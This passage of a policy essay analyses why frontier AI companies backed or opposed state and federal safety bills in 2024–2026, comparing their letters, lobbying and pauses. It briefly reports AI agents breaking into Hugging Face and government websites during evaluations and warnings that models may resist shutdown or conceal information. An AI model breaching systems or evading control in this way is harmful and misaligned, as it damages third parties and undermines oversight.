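The letter does not read like an attempt to win over Trump. Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order, and the next month Kwon called that order a landmark and asked Congress to strengthen an institute Biden had created. He cited two Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, as fellow opponents of the bill. He was writing to a Democrat, with a copy to Newsom, so he would probably have cited Democratic allies whatever election result he expected. Pelosi and Lofgren did oppose the bill, though. Lofgren warned in a letter of 7 August that "kill switches" would "decimate the ecosystems" around AI models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).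 On 19 August, after the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw "substantial problems" with the bill.

OpenAI could oppose SB 1047 without offending the leaders of either party, whoever it expected to win the election. Musk supported the bill, although he had endorsed Trump in July and was closer to him than any other head of a frontier company. If opposing the bill had been a way to please Trump, Musk should have been among the first to oppose it.

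## Why companies under the same pressures took different positions

All six frontier companies dealt with the same president and the same Chinese rivals in 2025 and 2026, and most needed capital. They still took different sides on the same bills, as they had on SB 1047 in 2024.

In 1843, John Stuart Mill described the method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one. If they turn out differently, that one difference is probably the cause, or part of it. A cause that both cases share can't explain the different outcomes by itself. Trump's return to power may explain why OpenAI and Google both asked for preemption in March 2025, but Anthropic wrote to the same White House that month and did not ask for it.

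A shared pressure can still help explain why companies took different positions if it affects some more than others, just as a rise in interest rates hurts firms with large debts most. But we need a measure of each company's exposure that doesn't depend on how the company behaved.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the most alike of the six companies. Neither has a parent company, both depend on investors and on other companies' data centres, and both keep their best models closed. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI.

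### The moratorium and the first transparency laws

The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 was a simple test of companies' positions, because it offered them relief from state laws and imposed no federal duty in return. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times that June as "far too blunt an instrument". The Financial Times reported the same month that lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass it. In March, OpenAI had proposed that companies volunteering for federal testing receive relief from state laws in return.

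After the Senate rejected the moratorium, the companies faced state bills that were much milder than SB 1047. Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) compared proposals in California, New York and Michigan and found that all three had dropped SB 1047's liability for developers and focused on transparency. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would also have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, and the Michigan bill also required outside audits.

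Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let a federal agreement or the European code count as compliance. Their positions on New York's RAISE Act differed less. Anthropic took no official position on the June version, and its co-founder Jack Clark criticised the fines as a danger to smaller companies. OpenAI later said that it had worked with legislators in both states on their safety laws. Anthropic's hesitation over the RAISE Act is weak evidence that it judged bills on their contents, since a company that supported regulation only for its image would have had less reason to be selective.

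### A liability shield in Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed most sharply in the spring of 2026, over Illinois bill SB 3444. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability if their models caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have extended to cases in which a model helped someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

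According to Tolomia (2026), *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, a developer qualified for the liability shield only if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer could skip the safety protocol for a new model if it did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" from one it had already evaluated (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*).

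Wired reported OpenAI's support for the bill on 9 April. OpenAI told the magazine that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. Within about a week, Anthropic had publicly opposed the bill, and Cesar Fernandez, its head of state government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

SB 3444 would have excused developers for ordinary carelessness as well as for harms they couldn't foresee. There is a case for some protection, since a developer can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. But law professor Anat Lior told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, said that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

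Wired expected the bill's thresholds to cover all the largest American laboratories, so Anthropic would have benefited from the same shield. Its opposition is hard to explain if it only wanted to reduce its costs. However, experts thought the bill unlikely to pass, so Anthropic gave up little by opposing it and got a flattering contrast with its main rival. SB 3261, which Anthropic supported instead, would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. That would probably have cost OpenAI more than Anthropic, because OpenAI's best-known product is a chatbot for the general public and Anthropic sells mostly to businesses.

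By mid-May OpenAI had retreated. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to a Transformer item reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help harmonise state laws, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement.

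This is hard to accept, because the shield was the bill's most important provision and OpenAI had wanted something similar before. In March 2025 it asked the White House for protection from liability. In October 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was "in agreement" with her about a bill that would give AI companies civil immunity in certain cases, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*.

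OpenAI's retreat also took only about five weeks. The president and the China policy stayed the same during that time, but the bill attracted a lot of hostile attention. The commercial explanation fits best. On that account, the damage to OpenAI's reputation came to outweigh the value of legal protection it was unlikely to get.

### Audits in Illinois and Massachusetts

In the same testimony, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a stronger bill that began as SB 3261 and also had Anthropic's support. The bill requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and undergo annual audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits check whether developers have followed their own frameworks. New York had removed a similar audit requirement from the RAISE Act because of industry opposition.

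Much of the industry opposed SB 315 too. Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of start-ups, told legislators that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers (Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026)), though the bill's revenue threshold should exempt most of those firms. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group with Google among its members, objected that the bill would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors", according to an article on SoylentNews. NetChoice, another trade association, complained in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that neither companies nor auditors could measure terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk". That complaint is reasonable, since AI auditing is a young profession. However, a trade group's objection doesn't prove that every member shares it.

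Anthropic and OpenAI had less to fear from the audits. Fernandez said the law's requirements matched what leading companies were already doing voluntarily. Still, OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is more informative than its support for SB 53, which it already had to obey. The audits added a duty that neither California nor New York had imposed, so they made state laws less alike, as Kudon also pointed out. A company that only wanted uniform state laws would have asked Illinois to leave the audits out. OpenAI also supported the bill despite Trump's order discouraging states from regulating AI, which doesn't fit the accommodation explanation.

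The Illinois law, like California's and New York's, lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, which is close to what OpenAI had asked Newsom for in 2025. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois accepts such a standard only if it requires outside audits at least as rigorous as those the state requires. A purely voluntary testing agreement would therefore not be enough.

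In Massachusetts, Anthropic then found itself at odds with both OpenAI and Google over the state Senate's proposal for independent evaluations every four months, The Information reported. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) described the proposal as an attempt at the strictest state safeguards in the country. EIN Presswire's *Fact Sheet & Highlights* describes a milder version of the Senate's economic development bill, which required safety frameworks but left a commission to consider whether outside audits should be compulsory.

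A statement OpenAI published in July, before the dispute became public, makes its reasons clearer. In it, Lehane listed independent audits among the essential elements of a state law, but warned against "policy creep" and said that states should not conduct highly technical reviews, which federal experts with access to classified systems could do better. Evaluating every four months whether a company's models are dangerous is more expensive than auditing once a year whether the company kept its promises, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to do the evaluations.

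The distinction is coherent, and it also suits OpenAI. Developers may release several models between annual audits, so an audit that checks whether they kept their promises could miss a danger that an evaluator would find. In the summer of 2026, the federal government had no compulsory evaluations to replace the ones OpenAI opposed in Massachusetts.

### What each company told California

The companies' letters to Newsom in October 2026 can be compared more closely because both answered the same request. On 18 September, Newsom had signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which directed state agencies to recommend further safeguards for the most powerful models by 16 November. The order cites recent cases in which AI agents had tried to defeat security measures, and mentions a law, signed earlier that month, under which the state will certify independent evaluators.

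iXBT's *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* summarises the two submissions.

| Question | Anthropic, 15 October | OpenAI, 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| Who may halt a model? | The developer, and a court at the attorney general's request if an independent evaluation confirms a risk of catastrophe | Whichever company controls the operation: the developer, the computing provider or the business using the model |
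| What can they halt? | Deployment, internal use or further development | Training, a single agent, access to tools or networks, or a whole service |
| Who pays the evaluators? | A common fund managed by the state | No proposal in iXBT's account |
| How often do outsiders check? | They assess developers' safety claims, with new risk reports due at least every six months | A compliance audit every year, and technical evaluations when serious risks appear |

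Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on more than the table shows. Both wanted wider reporting of incidents, including cases where a model gets around its restrictions. Both also rejected a single off switch. Anthropic proposed "circuit breakers" that could isolate one agent, one customer or an entire model. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to use their emergency controls as well as build them, and pointed out that a developer can't always shut down copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

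The OpenAI and Anthropic proposals differed mainly on what happens if a developer sees the danger and does nothing. Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer would have broken the law, and the state could presumably punish it afterwards. Under Anthropic's, the attorney general could go to court while the model was still running. That is more power than Anthropic wanted the state to have under SB 1047, but the attorney general could use it only after an independent evaluator had confirmed the risk.

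Anthropic's plan for a common fund also goes further than a company concerned only about cost would probably go. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. A state fund would remove some of this pressure, though evaluators would still need the developers' cooperation. The fund would also help Anthropic if business customers trust a test more when the seller hasn't paid for it directly.

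In November, Newsom's expert panel went beyond both letters. It recommended letting state officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). It also suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators itself, which is closer to Anthropic's position. The same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, so companies have good reason to think he would use a power to halt models.

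### Possible reasons for the differences

Founding beliefs are one possible explanation. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely over how to develop AI safely, and they hired people with similar concerns. Transformer reported that Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that the vast majority of his colleagues did not take the risk of extinction from advanced AI seriously. This is one person's impression, but it fits the difference between the two companies. Founding beliefs explain less about companies other than Anthropic, since OpenAI also began with a mission to make AI safe, and Musk warned about AI for years before he founded xAI.

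Differences in who their customers are explain some details of the companies' positions. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which pay for reliability, so it may gain from credible tests. A company with few young users risks little by supporting liability for harm to children. But Microsoft also sells mainly to businesses, and it took the opposite side from Anthropic on the moratorium.

Dependence on government favour fits OpenAI's position in early 2025. Anthropic also had a lot to lose in Washington, but it asked for stricter rules even after the administration had imposed sanctions on it, so this explanation doesn't fit its position.

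The choice between open and closed models matters most for Meta, which can't withdraw a model after publishing it. If this is the real reason for Meta's opposition, the company should object much less to rules on models it keeps closed. Openness can't explain the split between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Google, Meta and Microsoft have large businesses outside frontier AI. In March 2025 Google asked for a national approach to privacy as well as preemption of state laws on frontier models. It warned that export rules could put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers, and argued that companies that deploy a model should be liable for its misuse (Just Security compares the submissions). A cloud and advertising company would have wanted most of this even without a frontier model. Such a company may also prefer to leave an unpopular fight to its trade associations, which would make its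 own record look milder than its real position.

Six companies are too few to separate these five causes. Even if each cause had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, and six companies can cover at most six. The companies also aren't independent of one another. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Google has invested in Anthropic, and rivals often choose a position partly to differ from one another. The judgements below are therefore tentative, especially for the companies that have said least.

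| Company | Explanation that fits best | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Updated beliefs, starting from its founders' concern about risk | A draft federal bill that would override some state safety laws |
| OpenAI | Commercial, with some accommodation in early 2025 | Support for the Illinois audits |
| Google | Commercial, including the interests of its other businesses | It could afford to comply more easily than most of its rivals |
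| Meta | Commercial, because it releases open models | The moratorium it lobbied for covered far more than open models |
| Microsoft | Commercial, or changed beliefs about state rules | It supported licensing in 2023, when it had much the same customers |
| xAI | None of the four clearly; Musk's own views seem to matter most | He favoured SB 1047, but xAI later sued California |

The table omits the race with China because all six companies faced the same Chinese competitors. The race may have affected what their positions had in common, but attributing their differences to it would require evidence that some companies were more exposed to Chinese competition than others.

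Anthropic's draft bill is the most important exception in the table. The company shared it privately with a few congressional offices, and it leaked in the autumn of 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, all subjects on which Anthropic was advising California. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only if the risk involved more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

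Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that preemption should be "scalpel-like" and should come only with a very strong federal standard. He promised to clarify that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating developers' ability to shut models down. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the draft fell well short of such a standard, and that offering it as an opening bid suggested Anthropic would settle for even less. Cimino also acknowledged that some members of Congress would not support a bill unless it constrained regulation somewhere. Anthropic may have been anticipating what could pass, as OpenAI says it does. The two companies are closer, at least on preemption, than their public quarrels suggest.

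xAI's record is harder to interpret. Musk's support for SB 1047 suggested a willingness to accept binding state rules, but in December 2025 xAI sued California's attorney general over a law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed on the state's side, shows that xAI had taken the case to a federal appeals court. A company can favour safety rules and still object to revealing its data, so the two positions don't contradict each other. They do make it difficult to predict xAI's next one.

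### The same companies in Europe

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. If OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had come to believe that compulsory safety rules do more harm than good, they should have been as reluctant as Meta. Signing makes more sense if they were responding to the political power they faced in each place. The AI Act was already law, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches by developers of general-purpose models, and signing the code made it simpler to show compliance. In America, Congress might still have overridden the states. An objection only to having fifty different sets of rules could also explain why the companies accepted one set for the whole EU,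 but not why OpenAI asked Washington for voluntary testing.

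## The return to calls for binding rules in 2026

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for voluntary testing, and by September 2026 it was asking for mandatory regulation. Throughout that period Trump was president and opposed binding rules, and Chinese developers were close behind American ones. Because neither condition changed, neither can by itself explain OpenAI's reversal. This makes 2026 a better test of the four explanations than 2025, when all four predicted the same shift.

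### What OpenAI backed before the break-in

In its blueprint of 3 June 2026, OpenAI proposed a national framework based on what the state safety laws had in common, a stronger CAISI, and a plan to prepare the rest of the government for threats to security and public safety. The proposals included compulsory CAISI evaluations, so by then OpenAI had returned to calling for binding federal rules.

In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The attack came a month after the blueprint, so it can't have caused OpenAI to call for binding rules again, but it may have made OpenAI more insistent.

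Several earlier events could have caused the return to calls for binding rules. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown what a frontier model could do to computer security, which fits the explanation that companies updated their beliefs. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing in June, which fits the commercial explanation. The White House had also just issued its own order on AI security, so OpenAI could ask for more rules without seeming hostile to the administration.

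State law had changed too. In March 2025 OpenAI could still hope that the federal government would override state laws without replacing them. By June 2026 the Senate had rejected the moratorium, and California and New York had passed transparency laws. A developer that can't avoid binding rules has a reason to want a single set, preferably the one it already follows. OpenAI's support for a federal version of the state laws may therefore reflect its narrower options as much as any new view of the danger.

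### The statement of 9 September

Lehane acknowledged that his list for Congress came from the June blueprint, but he added a call for Congress to act before it adjourned. He said OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", even if OpenAI would have designed it differently. He mentioned "several serious frontier safety proposals" in Congress but endorsed none by name.

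Lehane also made more specific requests. He wanted developers to be required to monitor their models for misalignment, which he defined as pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries. He also wanted them to be required to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose security their models had bypassed during development or testing. He did not mention Hugging Face, but the second requirement covers almost exactly what happened there. The break-in seems to have influenced which rules OpenAI asked for more than whether it asked for rules.

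He also endorsed four California bills.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would carry most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organisations able to assess AI risks | Those organisations and the state |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register, stay independent and be transparent | Auditors |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Chatbot providers, probably including OpenAI |
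| AB 1864 | Require makers of synthetic genes and gene-synthesis machines to follow federal screening standards | Biotechnology firms |

Three of the four bills place their main duties on someone other than OpenAI. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could no longer change their text, only help persuade Newsom to sign them. On SB 813, Lehane added that OpenAI would prefer that Congress, rather than a state, require independent assessments.

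Lehane didn't say which of these bills OpenAI had reconsidered because of the "recent jump in capabilities". That explanation makes sense for AB 1864, since a more capable model could better help someone design a pathogen, and for the two bills on assessors and auditors, since more dangerous models need better inspectors. It makes much less sense for SB 1119, because chatbots less capable than frontier models can also harm children.

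Lehane pointed to evidence of a jump in AI capabilities, including what OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, could do and research in which OpenAI's agents did some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. But he gave the jump as a reason for supporting some state bills. It can't explain why OpenAI wanted compulsory federal testing in June, unless the jump had begun well before Astra's release.

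### Pacing and the White House accord

Three days later Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees, for democratic governments and industry to cooperate on the pace of development, and for safety talks with China alongside continued export controls. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal and promised the evaluators permanent access.

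One reason Anthropic's CEO gave for slowing AI development was that AI had begun to help build its own successors. Another was the attack on Hugging Face, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet in six to 12 months. Anderson Morris's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* makes clear that he was not asking companies to stop training models.

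Altman agreed the same day. He said pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Two days later he welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said OpenAI needed neither legislation nor an antitrust exemption to begin (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Amodei had asked for one because competitors that agree to slow down together may break competition law. OpenAI had started writing a "safety case" before each training run it expected to increase capabilities significantly. A safety case is a documented argument that the risks are acceptable.

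This partly answers Sacks, who said that month that the companies could slow down without anyone's permission. Altman accepted that they could, but that leaves open whether OpenAI would slow down much while its rivals carried on.

The White House accord followed on 29 September. Amodei later wrote that it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but it was voluntary. Signing it reveals little about what a company believes or wants, because a company had reason to sign whether it feared AI, wanted to please Trump or hoped to avoid a law. Nvidia signed, although its chief executive had told Trump in an onstage phone call that there was too much alarmism about AI, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI and Anthropic signed while asking Congress for more.

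### Before and after the midterms

Two days before the election, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Lehane's team at OpenAI had been saving policy proposals since August, "some new and some repackaged", to release once voters had changed Washington. Lehane called election day an "electoral portal from one era to the next". The package included "speed limits" for the most powerful systems, help for workers, and a plan to rename data centres "AI compute campuses". OpenAI also had the 2028 presidential candidates in mind.

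The Democrats won both chambers. On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay. Within hours, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*.

Amodei's five principles were compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. He presented them as an outline for a statute. Altman and Brockman wanted evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passes each new threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next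 word is equivalent to a choice among 10 equally likely words, so a lower figure means better predictions. For a fair comparison, developers would have to use the same test text.

The OpenAI essay was more ambitious than Lehane's statement but vaguer about the law. In September Lehane asked for mandatory regulation, whereas Altman and Brockman wrote mainly about standards that companies would share.

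Other companies partly joined these calls. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation", as VandeHei and Allen reported in December. Suleyman's remark goes further than anything Microsoft had said since it turned against pre-approval in 2025. But he made it in an interview and was supporting regulation in general, which is much easier than supporting a specific bill.

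### What moved and what stayed the same

| Circumstance | March 2025 | September 2026 | Explanation it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president | Wanted to remove barriers to AI | Called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" | Accommodation |
| China | Close behind | Still close behind | China race |
| Capabilities | Models that reason step by step | Agents that do some research tasks lasting days | Updated beliefs |
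| Incidents | No attack like the one on Hugging Face | Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Updated beliefs, commercial |
| State laws | Many bills, no frontier safety law | Laws in California and New York | Updated beliefs about what can pass, commercial |
| Public opinion | Less concern | Growing concern about security and jobs | Accommodation, commercial |
| Elections | Midterms 20 months away | Midterms eight weeks away | Accommodation |
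| Share listings | OpenAI raising money privately | OpenAI had filed, Anthropic was preparing to | Commercial |

The 2026 calls for binding rules weaken the China-race explanation the most. If fear of Chinese progress had led OpenAI to ask for voluntary testing, OpenAI should have asked for the same in 2026. Lehane still mentioned American leadership that year, but as a reason for rules. He wrote that a technical lead would matter little if people did not trust AI enough to adopt it. In 2025 he had used American leadership to argue for relief from rules, and since he used it to support opposite requests, concern about it probably did not cause either one.

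Concern about China seems to limit how much regulation Anthropic will ask for. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly for fear of authoritarian states, and he puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and then negotiate a joint slowdown with China.

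The accommodation explanation fails if OpenAI was trying to please Trump, because it asked for binding rules while he was dismissing the need for them. But OpenAI may have been trying to please the next Congress, and the timing fits that fairly well. Suppose the invented company from earlier, which looks three years ahead and weighs every month equally, cares only about Congress. In March 2025 the sitting Congress had 22 of those 36 months left, so even a certain Democratic victory would not have given the company a reason to switch. By 3 June 2026 only seven months were left, and a Democratic chance above 62 per cent (18 ÷ 29) would have been enough. By 9 September the threshold had fallen to about 56 per cent.

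A company in that position would also be likely to stay polite to the White House, as OpenAI did. It welcomed Trump's June order, signed his accord, and stopped commenting on chip controls until after the election.

One problem with this explanation is that OpenAI did not wait for the new Congress. In September Lehane asked the sitting Republican Congress to act before it adjourned, though he may have felt safe asking because he expected it to do nothing. A company courting Democrats should also have made its firmest request for a law after they won, but Altman and Brockman made a less definite one then. Anticipation also fails to explain why Meta, which faced the same election, was only starting to repair its relations with Democrats at the end of October and did not ask for binding rules. It explains how OpenAI presented its November proposals better than it explains the decision the company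 had made by June.

The order of events supports the explanation that companies updated their beliefs, because capabilities rose before the companies asked for stricter rules. The explanation also predicts that companies with direct experience of a danger will change most, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which moved furthest, had both seen their own models break into other organisations' systems. However, the same events changed the companies' finances.

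A company that has already slowed down for its own reasons loses less from a rule that slows everyone, and it may gain. OpenAI came close to making this argument itself when Altman and Brockman wrote that shared standards would avoid putting more cautious companies "at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). Executives would want to remove that disadvantage whether they feared an AI disaster or only wanted to keep up with Anthropic. The pause therefore strengthens the commercial explanation for what OpenAI said in the autumn, but not for what it said in June, before it had paused.

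### Investors, diverted attention and staff

Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook thought the calls for caution were aimed at investors. He told the Associated Press that the companies also seemed to be preparing for a political shift at the midterms, and that the largest could attract the money and chips smaller rivals need by presenting themselves as the safest bet. Sacks expects regulation to hold back smaller rivals, but on Rolfes's account the largest companies could do that through reputation alone.

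Anthropic's prospectus counts against the idea that the warnings about AI were for investors. Anthropic warns in it that models may resist shutdown or conceal information. But Mowshowitz found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and played down the danger "quite a lot". Anthropic apparently thought that buyers of its shares would prefer a normal company. However, lawyers write prospectuses and may have cut anything dramatic.

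Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, suspects that the companies don't want a law and that discussing one is a substitute for passing it, which is the opposite of capture. He told the Associated Press that all the talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect" political will that could have done some good. The voluntary accord fits this explanation because it gave the president something to announce instead of a bill. OpenAI's failure to name a federal bill fits too. Amodei's five principles fit less well because they include compulsory waiting times and a government power to block training. Legislators could copy these into a bill, which his company would then find hard to oppose. Kokotajlo could still be right about the effect, since even sincere essays can use up the public's attention.

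Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the related complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as military AI, surveillance and uncontrolled hacking. Her criticism is fair on military use, which the autumn statements mostly left out. It is weaker on hacking, because Amodei cited a real attack as one of his main reasons and Lehane asked for a requirement to report such attacks.

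Employees, whom the four explanations mostly leave out, may also have influenced the companies' positions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the week of Amodei's first essay and said that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In December VandeHei and Allen cited November reporting that many employees at both companies thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. A company has to listen to researchers it can't replace, and Amodei describes how this pressure spreads between companies. He asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those firms then take an interest in the same practices.

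### What the companies gave up

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, the same month that the evaluation firm Transluce revealed that OpenAI agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. OpenAI said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", which is probably true, but almost any company would have paused. Even a company interested only in profit would want to find out what had gone wrong before its agents did it again, if only to avoid lawsuits. The pause is evidence that OpenAI took the incidents seriously, but it doesn't explain why the company wants a law.

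OpenAI's postponed listing is harder to judge. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns, and called even a 10 per cent risk of human extinction by the end of the decade unacceptable. This reason makes sense if public shareholders would make it harder for OpenAI to slow down. But share prices were falling that autumn, several companies were delaying their listings, and OpenAI's losses had grown in the second quarter, as Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* noted. A company with purely commercial motives might also have waited. Anthropic went ahead in the same market, so market conditions alone did not force OpenAI to postpone.

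Anthropic's best-known sacrifice is its delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic had hoped to sell about $100 billion of shares, and The Business Times called the listing the biggest in history. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic had already disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its prospectus of 26 October, where it wrote that it had put off the work "for more than a month" to protect its model from theft. Anthropic's caution therefore predates the share sale, even though Amodei announced the delay afterward.

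The delay moved the start of pretraining from November to January. If Anthropic's closest rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half of the lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. This distinguishes the delay from OpenAI's pause. But a profit-seeking company also wants to stop thieves from copying its most valuable asset, and could have accepted a short delay for that reason.

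Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. This is true, but a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the claim is more credible than one in an essay. The delay does not seem to have hurt the share price, which rose on the day of the announcement by about 7 per cent according to Tech Trenches and more than 10 per cent according to The Business Times. But the shares had fallen the week before, and index funds had to buy them that day, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the essay.

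Another of Anthropic's commitments shows more clearly how much the company will do alone. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Until Congress does so, Anthropic will wait 14 days, with an exemption for work on safety and security. The gap between 14 and 60 days is roughly how much competition shortens the wait, based on Anthropic's own estimate of how long it can delay. The 14-day wait is consistent with a company that is worried about the risk but unwilling to fall behind competitors because of it, and also with one that chose a wait too short to hurt its business.

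Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold Mythos from February to June is more informative than either. Amodei wrote in October that the decision had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay was longer than the one in autumn, and Anthropic chose it before calls for caution had become common in the industry. A less scrupulous company could have done the same for fear of being blamed for a cyberattack, but perhaps not for four months.

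Outside evaluators have received less access than the promise suggested. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither company has given them the full access an employee has, because both have trade secrets to protect. He still considers what the companies have done useful.

### Bills, passed and pending

By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no frontier safety law. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the three export-control bills, which legislators were trying to attach to a defence bill that had to pass before the end of the year. The export-control bills would bind chip suppliers and Chinese buyers, not the two companies.

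The states had done more. Illinois passed its audit law with the support of both companies. In September, Newsom signed a California law on certifying evaluators that matches SB 813, one of the four bills OpenAI had endorsed.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI on federal legislation by writing its own bill, but its position on preemption changed during the autumn. The leaked draft would have overridden some state safety laws, a concession to members of Congress who wanted less regulation. In his 30 November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. By then, critics had attacked the draft. Democrats had also won Congress, so Anthropic had less need to offer Republicans anything. Anthropic has the steadiest record of the companies, but it too seems to adjust its terms to suit the legislators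 who will vote on them.

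## What companies disclosed, spent and said in private

Companies have less control over some evidence than over their essays and testimony. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, some political groups have to name their donors, and people write private emails without expecting a court to publish them.

### Why a prospectus is worth reading

A company that offers shares to the American public for the first time has to describe the main risks of buying them. If it leaves out something important, investors who lose money can sue, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. So the company has a strong reason to disclose awkward facts.

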